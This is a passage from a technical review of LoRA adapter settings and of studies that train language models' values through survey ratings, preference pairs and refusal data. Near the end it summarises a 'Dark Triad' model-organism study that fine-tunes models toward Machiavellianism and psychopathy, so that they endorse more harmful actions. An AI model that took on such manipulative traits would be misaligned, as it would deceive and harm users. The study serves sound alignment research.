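In value experiments too, the learning rate is one of the first things to check if an adapter fails to change a model's advice, or changes it less than activation steering does.

### Why rank hardly affects the first steps

Dividing $\alpha$ by $r$ makes the start of training almost independent of rank. Suppose the first step uses one input $x$ and the Adam algorithm with learning rate $\eta$. Adam rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by about $\eta$ on the first step, however large or small its gradient is. The gradient for column $b_i$ of $B$ points along $g\,(a_i\cdot x)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. After one step, then,

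$$b_i = -\eta\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(a_i\cdot x)$$

and the adapter adds to the output for $x$

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i\cdot x)\,b_i \;=\; -\,\alpha\,\eta\;\Big[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}|a_i\cdot x|\Big]\;\text{sign}(g)$$

The bracket is an average over the rows of $A$. Its expected size depends on how large the random starting values in $A$ are, but not on the number of rows. A rank-256 adapter has 16 times as many pairs as a rank-16 adapter, but each pair counts for a sixteenth as much, so the model's output changes by about the same amount. Thinking Machines Lab reports that early learning curves were nearly the same across ranks, and that the best learning rate varied by a factor of less than 2 between rank 4 and rank 512.

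The size of the first steps depends on the product of $\alpha$, the learning rate of $B$ and the starting scale of $A$. Doubling $\alpha$ and halving the learning rate of $B$ leaves the training run unchanged. Most software uses one learning rate for both matrices, so halving it also slows the training of $A$.

The speed at which $A$ changes matters because its rows determine which inputs the adapter responds to. With the usual initialization and an input of width 4,096, the entries of $A$ start between about −0.016 and 0.016. Adam moves each entry by roughly the learning rate per step, so at $10^{-4}$ an entry needs about 150 steps in one direction to move half the width of that range. Three epochs on 137 pairs of answers in batches of 8 take only about 50 steps. The adapter would finish with nearly the same random input directions it started with, and its effect on prompts outside the training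 set would depend partly on that random initialization.

### Rank-stabilized scaling

Some researchers, including Alderete and colleagues, divide $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$. Kalajdzievski proposed this in 2023 and called it rank-stabilized scaling. Kalajdzievski argued that under the usual scaling an adapter's gradients shrink as its rank grows, so extra rank brings no benefit.

Plain gradient descent, which does not rescale gradients as Adam does, shows the effect most simply. Its first step changes the output for $x$ by

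$$-\,\eta\Big(\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big)^2 g\sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i\cdot x)^2$$

The sum grows in proportion to $r$ while the squared factor, $\alpha^2/r^2$, shrinks as $1/r^2$, so the change shrinks as $1/r$. With a scaling factor of $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, the squared factor is $\alpha^2/r$, so the change no longer depends on the rank.

Under Adam, the size of the first step doesn't depend on rank with the usual $\alpha/r$ scaling. Switching to rank-stabilized scaling, $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, multiplies it by $\sqrt{r}$, so at rank 256 the first step becomes 16 times larger if nothing else changes. According to Thinking Machines Lab, raising $\alpha$ at high ranks and lowering the learning rate to compensate is equivalent to letting $A$ change more slowly. It also found that high ranks help on large datasets under the usual scaling, provided the learning rate is well chosen. Rank-stabilized scaling is therefore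 a reasonable convention, but using high ranks doesn't require it.

The same value of $\alpha$ scales $BA$ by different amounts under the two conventions. Alderete and colleagues use rank 16 and $\alpha = 64$, which multiplies $BA$ by 16. The usual formula would multiply it by 4.

### The settings of three value studies

Three studies that train adapters on values used very different ranks. Nie and colleagues train on ratings of value statements, Poole and Jahanbakhsh on pairs of advice, and Maiya and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, on written descriptions of a character.

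| Study | Method | Rank | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/r$ | Learning rate | $\alpha\,\times$ learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, Llama and Qwen | Survey ratings, SFT | 256 | 512 | 2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.051 |
| Nie and colleagues, Falcon | Survey ratings, SFT | 256 | 1,024 | 4 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.102 |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Paired advice, DPO | 16 | 32 | 2 | not listed with the adapter settings | – |
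| Maiya and colleagues | Written character | 64 | 128 | 2 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.006 |

In every run except the one on Falcon, $\alpha$ is twice the rank. The multiplier in front of $BA$ therefore stays at 2 while the ranks differ by a factor of 16, so the rank doesn't measure how strongly each study intervened.

Adapters with the same $\alpha/r$ can also differ in strength. If $\alpha$ is always twice the rank, a higher rank brings a higher $\alpha$, and under Adam the first steps grow with $\alpha$. The last column gives a rough comparison, assuming the usual initialization and ignoring warm-up, the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of a run. At the full learning rate, the survey adapters for Llama and Qwen begin with steps about eight times as large as those of the character adapters. The sample settings for supervised fine-tuning in Hugging Face's guide use rank 256,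 as the survey study does, but with $\alpha = 16$ and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. That gives an $\alpha/r$ of 0.0625, and $\alpha$ times the learning rate is 0.003.

The length of training also matters. Nie and colleagues train for up to ten passes through their data and stop early when the model no longer improves. Their Falcon adapters had the largest multiplier and produced the smallest average drop in ratings on held-out statements, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the multiplier. Such studies would be easier to compare if authors reported the size of the trained update, for instance the norm of $(\alpha/r)BA$ as a share of the norm of $W$, alongside the settings that produced it.

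### How much there is to learn

A rank-1 adapter has far more room than survey ratings can fill. An answer on a six-point scale carries at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. Nie and colleagues build 16,000 survey examples, so if only the rating is trained, the answers carry at most

$$16{,}000 \times \log_2 6 \approx 41{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

This upper limit is higher than it needs to be, because the 16,000 examples are different wordings of 594 statements. Each statement has the same rating in every wording, which lowers the limit to about 1,500 bits. For values that training isn't meant to change, that rating is the one the model gave most often before training. The model therefore has little to learn beyond giving statements about security a rating of 1.

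An adapter of rank 1 on all seven matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has 2.6 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier research that found networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, this adapter could store about 5 million bits, over 120 times the upper limit. At rank 256, it would have 671 million parameters.

The conclusion still holds if the model is also trained on the prompts. A language model needs about 1 bit per token to encode text, so at 80 tokens per prompt the examples would contain about 1.3 million bits, and much less after accounting for repetition.

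Adapters trained on preference pairs have even more spare capacity. The rule of thumb in the Thinking Machines Lab guide is that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the answers it learns from. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have about 137 pairs per value. If each answer were 200 tokens long, the answers for one value would total about 55,000 tokens, while the attention adapters have 13.6 million parameters.

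Reinforcement learning supplies even less information. If a model gets one reward at the end of each answer, training can extract about 1 bit from that answer, however long it is. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which would supply about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning when each method used its best learning rate. Larger runs with Qwen3 8B on harder problems gave the same result, and the adapted models also learned to check their work and backtrack. Hugging Face repeated the comparison on its own 3-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, and the rank-1 adapter's reward curve matched that of full fine-tuning. Rewards for self-directed advice would carry no more bits than rewards for correct mathematics answers, and they might well be noisier.

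Capacity could become a limit when the training data consist of long answers. Ten thousand answers of 300 tokens each contain 3 million tokens, slightly more than the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. By the rule of thumb, rank 2 would be enough.

If a survey-trained model rates security low but still advises users to keep their jobs, the cause is not a lack of adapter capacity. A larger adapter would not separate a rule about security from a rule about which digit to write, but different training data might. When Alderete and colleagues trained their LoRA classifiers to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training them to write a contentless sentence of the same length did not improve accuracy. Their task was to detect unsafe prompts, but the same experiment would be easy to run on value ratings.

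### Attention or feed-forward

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many later users did the same. Thinking Machines Lab found this a poor choice. On Llama 3.1 8B, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, despite having almost the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not improve results further. The pattern held on a small reasoning dataset, in reinforcement learning on mathematics, and in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward modules.

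The article tentatively explains this by proposing that the effect of training on one example on another depends on how similar their gradients are, summed over all the weights. Feed-forward matrices dominate that sum because they hold about four fifths of the weights in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On this account, an adapter generalises from example to example much as full fine-tuning would when it covers these matrices, but not when it omits them.

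Poole and Jahanbakhsh adapt only the attention matrices (query, key, value and output). If the result on loss also holds for values, their adapters learn less from the 137 pairs than feed-forward adapters would, and their comparison with activation steering understates what LoRA can do. The result may not hold for values, because attention controls how much "good pension" and "eight months of savings" each contribute to the advice.

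### Refusal at rank 1

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) comes closest to testing these choices on behaviour related to values. Models trained to reason at length often become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training them to refuse again tends to damage their reasoning, an effect that earlier researchers named the "safety tax".

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning changes more than it needs to. They measured the stable rank of its updates, a rough count of the directions that matter, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100. Other researchers had found that refusal depends on one or a few directions in a model's activations, so a rank-1 update might be enough.

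The experiments used three reasoning models that DeepSeek had built on Qwen and Llama, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, each preceded by a brief thought that the model should not answer. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes through the data and LoRA for ten, normally at rank 1 on the feed-forward matrices only. After every pass, the models were tested on 310 requests that break usage policies and on a second set covering 14 kinds of harm, and another model judged whether each response was safe. Reasoning was tested on competition mathematics, science questions and programming.

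Full fine-tuning made the models much safer and worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. It slipped a little for the 14-billion model on programming and for the 8-billion model on mathematics, and improved for the 7-billion model across the tests. The paper shows these scores as plots, without a table of numbers. (Its text defines the safety score as the share of harmful responses, but in the plots a higher score means a safer model.)

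They then varied the adapter on the 14-billion-parameter model and judged each version by the best combinations of safety and reasoning it reached during training.

| Choice | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 against higher ranks | Rank 1 best on mathematics, at or near the best on science |
| Modules | Feed-forward alone, or with attention | About equal |
| Feed-forward matrix | Gate, up or down | Up alone as good as all three, and better on programming; down clearly worse |
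| Layers, out of 48 | 5–20, 17–32 or 25–40 | 17–32 best, and close to using every layer |

No version adapted attention alone, so the experiment isn't evidence for or against Poole and Jahanbakhsh's choice. The success of the up matrix is also unexplained. The gate matrix has more influence over which units are active, so one might have expected it to matter most for a decision such as whether to refuse.

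Using the same learning rate for both methods, $5\times10^{-5}$, weakens the comparison with full fine-tuning, because the best rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may have damaged reasoning because its learning rate was too high. Testing after each pass partly addresses this, since the early versions had trained less, but only a separate learning-rate search for each method would show how much of the safety tax comes from the rank of the update. The comparison between ranks is fairer because $\alpha$ was 16 throughout, so adapters of different rank started with steps of similar size.

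Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analyse when LoRA should succeed, in a simplified setting where each task is a linear map. The model starts with the map for an old task and trains until it fits a new one as well as its rank allows. Let $d_{\text{new}}$ and $d_{\text{old}}$ be the stable ranks of the two maps, let $k$ be the ordinary rank of the new one, and let $C$ be the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Then

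$$\text{loss on new task} \;\ge\; C\Big(1 - \frac{r}{d_{\text{new}}}\Big), \qquad \text{loss on old task} \;\lesssim\; C\,\frac{r-k}{d_{\text{old}}} \quad (r \ge k)$$

The first bound means that the adapter needs a rank comparable to the complexity of the new task. The second shows how much surplus rank can harm the old task. The new task's data contains a little noise that the old map turns into error, so once the adapter has fitted the new map, it uses any remaining rank to delete the strongest directions of the old one. Suppose the new task needs one direction and the adapter has rank 16. If the old map has 100 equally strong directions, the adapter deletes 15 of them and the old task's loss rises to at most about 15% of $C$. If the old map has only 15 directions, the adapter deletes them all.

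Real training stops long before it reaches this extreme. Nie and colleagues' adapters of rank 256 lowered their models' scores on a broad test of knowledge by only about 1 to 2 points. The analysis also assumes that the two tasks use separate directions in the input. This may be roughly true of refusing to explain how to build a weapon and solving an equation, but it is almost certainly false of giving bolder and sounder advice about jobs, because the same user message triggers both.

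When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, to refuse, LoRA no longer preserved both safety and usefulness. They argue that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning, so surplus rank damages it more easily. This result comes from one small model, and its size could be the cause instead. Still, most value experiments start from instruction-tuned models, so this is the more relevant case for value researchers and limits what they can take from the study.

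Refusal is also simpler than a value, because the model has to recognise a kind of request and give one kind of answer. Making a model care less about security may take more than one direction, since it has to give security less weight when the user has savings and perhaps full weight when her children depend on her salary.

### Testing the settings on values

No controlled study seems to have compared ranks or modules on a measure of values. Nie and colleagues, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh, each compare a single LoRA adapter design with other ways of changing a model. The two designs differ in rank, training data and loss function, so comparing results across the studies doesn't isolate the effect of any single choice.

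The experiment would need little compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, rank-33 adapters on the attention matrices and rank-16 adapters on the feed-forward matrices each have about 28 million parameters. A researcher could train both on the same answers about security, with the same $\alpha$ and a separate learning-rate search for each, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Repeating the runs is essential because, in a simulation that Alderete and colleagues cite, comparisons based on one run per method missed three in four real differences. Nie and colleagues average their survey scores over three rounds of questioning, which reduces random variation in the answers but not in the training.

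The researcher should then compare adapters that lowered the held-out security ratings by the same amount. Otherwise, the adapter trained with larger steps will probably seem to have better modules. The useful measurement would be each adapter's effect on advice, since good results in the training format can hide large errors elsewhere. Alderete and colleagues' small classifiers beat a prompted model with 8 billion parameters on prompts like those they had trained on. But they labelled between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming as unsafe, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model.

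## Training an adapter on answers to value surveys

Value surveys make training data easy to produce. Each example pairs a statement with a one-digit rating, so nobody has to write good advice or judge which of two pieces of advice is better. Nie and colleagues trained adapters on these ratings alone, then looked for changes in the model's moral judgments and in its actions in text games.

### From 594 statements to ten adapters

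The survey is based on a taxonomy of 20 values, each divided into narrower goals such as "have no debts". A language model wrote about ten first-person statements set in everyday life for each goal, 594 in total. The researchers put these statements into differently worded questions. In one version, the model taking the survey rates how much the statement motivates its actions, from 1 (hardly ever) to 6 (consistently), and must reply with a single digit. Combining the statements and questions produced 16,000 prompts, grouped under Schwartz's ten values.

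Each statement's baseline was the rating the model gave most often across the wordings before training. To train the model to rate security lower, the researchers replaced the rating of each security statement with 1 and left all other statements at their baseline. If the model had given a 5 to both having a steady income and making one's own choices, it now learned to answer 1 to the first and 5 to the second. Without the unchanged ratings, a model could fit the training data perfectly by answering 1 to everything.

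The researchers repeated this for each of the ten values in three models, training a new adapter each time. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They also trained a control adapter on the same prompts with every rating at its baseline.

### Ratings of unseen statements

On statements not used in training, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon, 2.39 in Llama and 2.57 in Qwen. Ratings for the other nine values changed by 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points. The training therefore carried over to new statements about the same value and left the other values mostly unchanged.

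They fell well short of the training target, though. On average, a statement that started at 5 would end up near 2.5, while the target was 1. Some adapters also isolated the intended value less well than others. Llama's security adapter lowered security by 3.07 points but moved the other values by 0.89, the largest unintended change in the study.

Hedonism ratings hardly moved, falling by 0.58 points in Llama, 0.30 in Qwen and not at all in Falcon. Hedonism statements account for under 2% of the held-out answers. If their share of the training data was similar, failing to learn them would have raised the average loss only slightly, and training could have stopped before the model learned them.

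### Scoring a verdict

The next test uses 2,902 posts from "Am I the Asshole" (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, identified the central value in each conflict. It also predicted two verdicts, one from a person who holds that value strongly and one from a person who holds it weakly. The possible verdicts are at fault, not at fault and neutral.

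The adapted model does not write anything in this test. The researchers compute the probability it gives to each of the three labels, rescale the three so that they sum to 1, and compare them with the baseline. Let $\Delta p$ be the change in a label's probability. Because training lowers the value, the expected movement is towards the verdict of the person who holds it weakly. The measure, called Probability Gain, is

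$$\text{PG} = \Delta p_{\text{weak}} - \Delta p_{\text{strong}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta p_{\text{other}}$$

For the post about the refused loan, the expected shift is from "not at fault" to "at fault". Suppose training the security adapter changes the probabilities as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Verdict | Before | After | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At fault | 20% | 35% | +15 | +1 | 15.0 |
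| Not at fault | 70% | 50% | −20 | −1 | 20.0 |
| Neutral | 10% | 15% | +5 | +½ | 2.5 |

The Probability Gain is 37.5%. The most likely verdict is still that the writer did nothing wrong.

Probability that moves directly from one verdict to the opposite one counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the measure can reach 200%. A published gain of 10% can therefore mean that only 5 percentage points of probability moved to the opposite verdict.

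### Which values carried over

The average gain was 5.08% in Falcon, 10.58% in Llama and 18.50% in Qwen. If probability moved only from one verdict to the other, about 2.5, 5 and 9 percentage points moved. The gains differed widely between values. The figures below come from the detailed tables, which give slightly lower averages of 5.02%, 10.54% and 18.33%. Each group of three figures in the table lists Falcon, Llama and Qwen in that order.

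| Value | Drop in held-out rating | AITA posts | Probability Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1.84 / 2.37 / 2.96 | 500 | 12.51 / 25.62 / 8.72 |
| Stimulation | 3.27 / 2.21 / 3.25 | 13 | 8.85 / 24.81 / 29.45 |
| Hedonism | 0.00 / 0.58 / 0.30 | 20 | 8.13 / 17.85 / 17.34 |
| Achievement | 3.02 / 3.30 / 2.60 | 95 | 13.66 / 19.21 / 39.58 |
| Power | 1.50 / 1.57 / 1.86 | 243 | −0.87 / 7.43 / 5.35 |
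| Security | 2.76 / 3.07 / 2.99 | 500 | 10.64 / 12.35 / 60.66 |
| Conformity | 2.32 / 1.88 / 3.13 | 500 | −3.58 / −2.39 / −3.04 |
| Tradition | 2.13 / 2.65 / 1.68 | 31 | −4.61 / −3.55 / −1.39 |
| Benevolence | 2.58 / 3.57 / 3.53 | 500 | 3.48 / 9.04 / 13.98 |
| Universalism | 3.22 / 2.66 / 3.32 | 500 | 3.62 / 8.17 / 14.55 |

Five values (self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism) showed statistically significant gains in all three models. The significance tests treat each post as an observation, so they account for variation between posts but not between training runs.

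Qwen's lead comes almost entirely from the security posts. A gain of 60.66% means at least 30 percentage points of probability moved on the average security post. Without the security posts, Qwen's average falls to about 9.5% and Llama's to about 10.2%, which reverses the order of the two models. Qwen's lead is therefore not good evidence that it is generally easier to steer.

The drop in ratings poorly predicts the change in verdicts. Among the five values with 500 posts each, Qwen's ratings fell by similar amounts, between 2.96 and 3.53 points, while the gains ranged from −3% to 61%. For hedonism, ratings hardly fell, but verdicts moved in the expected direction in all three models, though on only 20 posts.

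### Conformity and the wording of the statements

Conformity is the clearest failure. The adapters rated unseen statements about following rules 1.88 to 3.13 points lower, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. When Nie and colleagues gave neutral verdicts no weight, Falcon's conformity gain rose from −3.58% to +1.69%, while the other two models' gains stayed negative.

The researchers suspected the wording of the conformity statements, many of which describe restraint, such as adhering to an organisation's protocols, while statements about other values describe something a person does. They counted the statements that contained a word from a list of constraint words ("obey", "rules", "maintain") and those that contained a word from a list of action words ("choose", "pursue", "contribute"). Constraint words appeared in 74.5% of conformity statements, but in less than 19%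 of statements in the three groups of values outside conservation.

As a test of the idea, GPT-4o was instructed to rewrite the conformity statements as actions while keeping the value and its positive tone. For self-direction, benevolence and universalism, it did the opposite. For example, "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies" became "Clear personal goals in education are important for maintaining motivation in my studies." New adapters were then trained on the rewritten statements.

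| Value | Direction of rewrite | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Constraint to action | −3.58 → 3.55 | −2.39 → 2.81 | −3.04 → 2.03 |
| Benevolence | Action to constraint | 3.48 → −0.57 | 9.04 → 1.32 | 13.98 → 10.36 |
| Universalism | Action to constraint | 3.62 → −0.22 | 8.17 → 2.16 | 14.55 → −11.76 |

Self-direction also weakened in all three models, falling from 8.72% to 0.33% in Qwen. The gains changed in both directions, as predicted, which is good evidence that wording matters. One possible reason is that a Reddit post recounts what somebody did, so a statement about doing something may produce activations closer to those of the post. An adapter trained on one would then have more effect on the other. Comparing the activations would test this explanation.

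Wording can't be the whole explanation. Security belongs to the same conservation group as conformity, and the published percentages imply that constraint words appear in about 48% of the security and tradition statements combined. Yet security transferred in every model, and in Qwen it transferred better than any other value. After the rewrites, conformity did transfer, but only weakly, with gains of 2% to 4%.

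The result for universalism in Qwen is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use this method. Both sets of statements express the same value and both adapters learned to rate it 1, but one adapter moved the verdicts away from universalism and the other moved them towards it.

### Training a value up

To raise a value, the researchers set its target rating to 6. They kept the same measure, so a successful change here is negative. The average changes were −0.61% in Falcon, −3.61% in Llama and −2.11% in Qwen, much smaller than the changes from lowering a value.

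This is partly because the models already rated most values highly. A statement that starts at 5 can fall by four points but rise by only one, so the adapter has less to learn. Self-direction did better than average, at −6.45% in Llama and −11.89% in Qwen. Security and universalism moved in the wrong direction in Qwen, by about 2.5% each.

Someone who wants a model to favour leaving the secure job could raise self-direction or lower security. On these figures, lowering security has the larger effect, with gains of 12.35% in Llama and 60.66% in Qwen. The comparison is rough because the two adapters were tested on different posts.

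### Playing for points

To test whether survey training changes how a model acts, as well as how it judges other people's conduct, Nie and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games. The model reads a scene and picks a numbered action, with instructions to complete achievements and score as many points as possible. Annotations on the actions record when it seeks power, breaks moral rules or harms other characters.

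Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, by 9.55 in Falcon, 3.08 in Llama and 7.30 in Qwen relative to the control. Moral violations also fell, by 1.43, 0.54 and 4.95 respectively. These results are consistent with the benchmark's design, since the games require what the survey statements on achievement describe.

Lowering the value that models placed on power had no consistent effect on power-seeking in the games. The power-seeking score fell by 1.69 in Falcon, did not change in Qwen and rose by 5.45 in Llama. Nie and colleagues point out that the survey statements mostly concern legitimate authority, wealth and recognition, while the games record power-seeking and its harmful side effects. An earlier version of the study changed several values at once, for example lowering power while raising concern for others, and reported less immoral and power-seeking play overall.

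In both the survey and the games, the model answers with a single digit. An adapter trained to write "1" more often might therefore pick action 1 more often, whatever the action is. That alone could lower a score by making choices less sensible. It can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the power adapters also learned to write extra 1s and Qwen's score rose by 6.64. Running the games with lettered actions would show whether the preference for "1" affects the scores.

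### Other methods and general ability

Nie and colleagues also tried DPO and activation steering on the same survey material. For both, a language model wrote an opposing version of each statement. In DPO, the chosen answer was the opposing statement for the target value and the original statement for every other value. For steering, they made the vectors from the same pairs and selected the layer where adding a vector lowered survey responses the most. The table gives the average Probability Gain in per cent.

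| Method | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on ratings | 5.02 | 10.54 | 18.33 |
| DPO on paired statements | 1.15 | −3.48 | 0.33 |
| Steering, attention output | 0.09 | 0.73 | 1.17 |
| Steering, residual stream | −0.83 | 0.92 | −0.33 |

Training on ratings clearly worked best, but this is weak evidence about DPO in general. The DPO pairs taught the model to prefer one bare statement over another, without a dilemma or request for advice. DPO did better in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, which used pairs of advice. The steering result is more informative, because the researchers had picked each layer for its effect on survey responses and the average effect on verdicts was still close to zero.

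Training on survey answers reduced general ability only slightly. Averaged over the ten adapters, the largest drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was Falcon's, from 68.10% to 65.85%, and the largest drop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was Llama's, from 77.79% to 75.75%. GSM8K problems usually need several steps of working, so the small loss there means the adapted models could probably still write more than one digit.

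### What the control leaves open

The control rules out practice at filling in surveys as an explanation, but it wasn't trained on many unusually low ratings. The security adapter was, and this may have made the model more disapproving in general as well as less concerned with security. An adapter that made a model more likely to blame people would show a gain on every post where someone who holds the value weakly would assign blame.

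That explanation is less likely because ratings for other values stayed nearly constant, and because rewording the statements changed the gains while the target ratings stayed at 1. A better control would set the ratings of an equal number of randomly chosen statements to 1. Testing the security adapter on posts about benevolence or tradition would also help, since the published gains were measured with each adapter on posts about its own value.

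Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained models to answer personality questionnaires like a person high in Machiavellianism (a manipulative, strategic outlook), narcissism or psychopathy. They edited the items so that half of the target answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which meant a model could not succeed by always disagreeing. The smallest dataset had 36 items. They used supervised fine-tuning on seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, so the results are about training on survey answers in general rather than LoRA specifically.

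The models trained on Machiavellianism averaged 4.22 out of 5 for that trait on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training one, up from 2.73 before training. Models trained on all three traits also endorsed more harmful actions in dilemmas where neither duty nor good consequences could justify them, 44.3% against 22.3%. A general habit of disagreeing can't explain this increase. But training was much less targeted than in the Schwartz experiments. Training on Machiavellianism also raised psychopathy from 2.16 to 3.86, and Lulla and colleagues report that overfitting to the short answers made the models less useful in general.

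Another difficulty is that a language model wrote the AITA labels. Two people rated how reasonable 290 of them were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.1 for the choice of value and 4.4 for the pair of verdicts. For the choice of value, the raters gave identical scores on only 58% of posts, but were within one point of each other on 93%. They were shown each label rather than asked to choose their own, so the ratings show that the labels are defensible, but not that people would have chosen the same ones.

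The fixed answer options matter more for the user with the studio idea. She would get several paragraphs of advice, whereas Nie and colleagues measured the probabilities of three labels. A shift of 5 points changes the most likely label only when the top two were already close, and it doesn't show whether the model would recommend resigning. Nie and colleagues list open-ended advice and dialogue among the things still to test.

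A lower rating is weak evidence of a weaker disposition, because an adapter that had learned only which digit to write would produce the same drop on held-out statements. The AITA gains suggest that some adapters, especially Qwen's security adapter, learned more than that. The conformity adapters seem to have learned only which digit to write.

### Adapters trained on cultural surveys

Other researchers have trained adapters on answers to the World Values Survey, which has covered subjects such as religion, family and government in more than 90 countries since 1981. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter for each of ten cultures and tested whether it could identify messages that people in that culture find offensive.

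The average F1 score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.8 to 27.2. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive with the share of offensive messages that the model flags. But the model's invalid replies, such as nonsense or answers that ignore the options, also fell from 20% to 15%. In the instruction-tuned version, invalid replies fell from 21% to 11%, while the F1 score fell from 30.0 to 28.0. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned to follow instructions from the survey, which is the practice effect that Nie and colleagues used a control to detect.

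If the adapters had learned about particular cultures, the Korean adapter should do best on Korean messages. With $M_{ij}$ for the F1 score of culture $i$'s adapter on culture $j$'s messages, the researchers measured this as

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

A score of 1 means that no adapter beats the local one. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76, so on average the local adapter reached 76% of the best adapter's result. Adding NormAd, a collection of everyday situations with the local norm for each, raised the score to 0.89 and F1 from 29.6 to 40.9. Adding Wikipedia articles as well lowered the score back to 0.76.

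The measure is flawed because ten identical adapters would also score 1, since each would tie for best everywhere. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.92 on survey data alone, which could mean that its adapters were well matched to their cultures or that they were nearly interchangeable. For Llama, a plot of the rankings supports the view that the adapters were well matched, as more of them did best on their own culture after the researchers added the situations. The gain from concrete situations also fits what Nie and colleagues found about action wording.

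A culture's average answer is a poor training target if people within it disagree. *Aligned but Flattened*, a 2026 paper whose models were also trained on the World Values Survey, reports that supervised fine-tuning improved cultural alignment but reduced diversity.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, worked with smaller groups. They gave models 63 profiles, each with a country, sex, age group and level of education, and compared the answers with those of real respondents who fitted the profile. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the model's distribution has to move along the answer scale, and how far, to match the human one. On a four-point scale, the distance is a third as large if every answer has to move from 1 to 2 as it is if every answer has to move from 1 to 4.

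They then trained LoRA adapters on the five profiles that each model represented worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the mismatch fell by 16.8% and all five profiles improved. The profiles it represented worst were elderly Americans before training and elderly Chinese people afterward.

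## Training adapters on preferred responses and rewards

Training on survey ratings changes a model's advice only if the model generalizes from ratings to advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead train on advice directly. They want one model to give each user advice that fits that user's priorities, so they train a separate adapter for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined list and choose among the adapters for each request.

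### Scenarios with two defensible answers

Language models wrote the training material. For each of 132 pairs of values from different parts of Schwartz's circle, they wrote about a dozen first-person requests for advice in which the two values conflict. Each request came with two short answers, one favouring each value. Three model judges labelled the values each answer expressed and checked that both answers were defensible. The researchers dropped scenarios in which an answer did not clearly express its intended value, which left 1,501.

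The adapter for each value was trained with DPO on the scenarios in which exactly one answer strongly expressed that value. That answer was the chosen response, and the other was the rejected response. The same scenario can be used to train adapters for several values, since an answer in favour of resigning, for example, may express both self-direction and stimulation.

The first adapters, trained on the short answers, gave replies too brief to deal with the conflict. So they had picked up the training answers' length as well as their values, even though both answers in each pair were short. The researchers then had GPT-4o expand both answers into full advice and trained the final adapters on these longer versions.

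Conflicts of this kind occur in ordinary use, though requests for advice are rare. A classifier found 92 requests for personal advice among 10,000 opening messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 23 of those requests involved a conflict between two important values.

### Choosing two values for one request

A user's strongest value may have nothing to do with her question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore multiply two numbers for each value $v$:

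$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

Here $u_v$ is the user's questionnaire score relative to her own average, and $r_v$ is the value's relevance to the request, which a language model rates as 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest products become the targets. With invented scores, the woman who wonders whether to leave her secure job might look like this:

| Value | User's score | Relevance | Product |
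|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of nature | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-direction | +1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Achievement | +0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Personal security | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The system would target self-direction and achievement, and ignore her concern for nature.

Targeted prompting puts the names and definitions of these two values into the instructions. It also lists as lower priorities up to two relevant values that the user ranks below her average. In this example, that is personal security. In a separate comparison, removing the lower priorities reduced agreement with users' profiles from 0.363 to 0.295, on the scale explained below.

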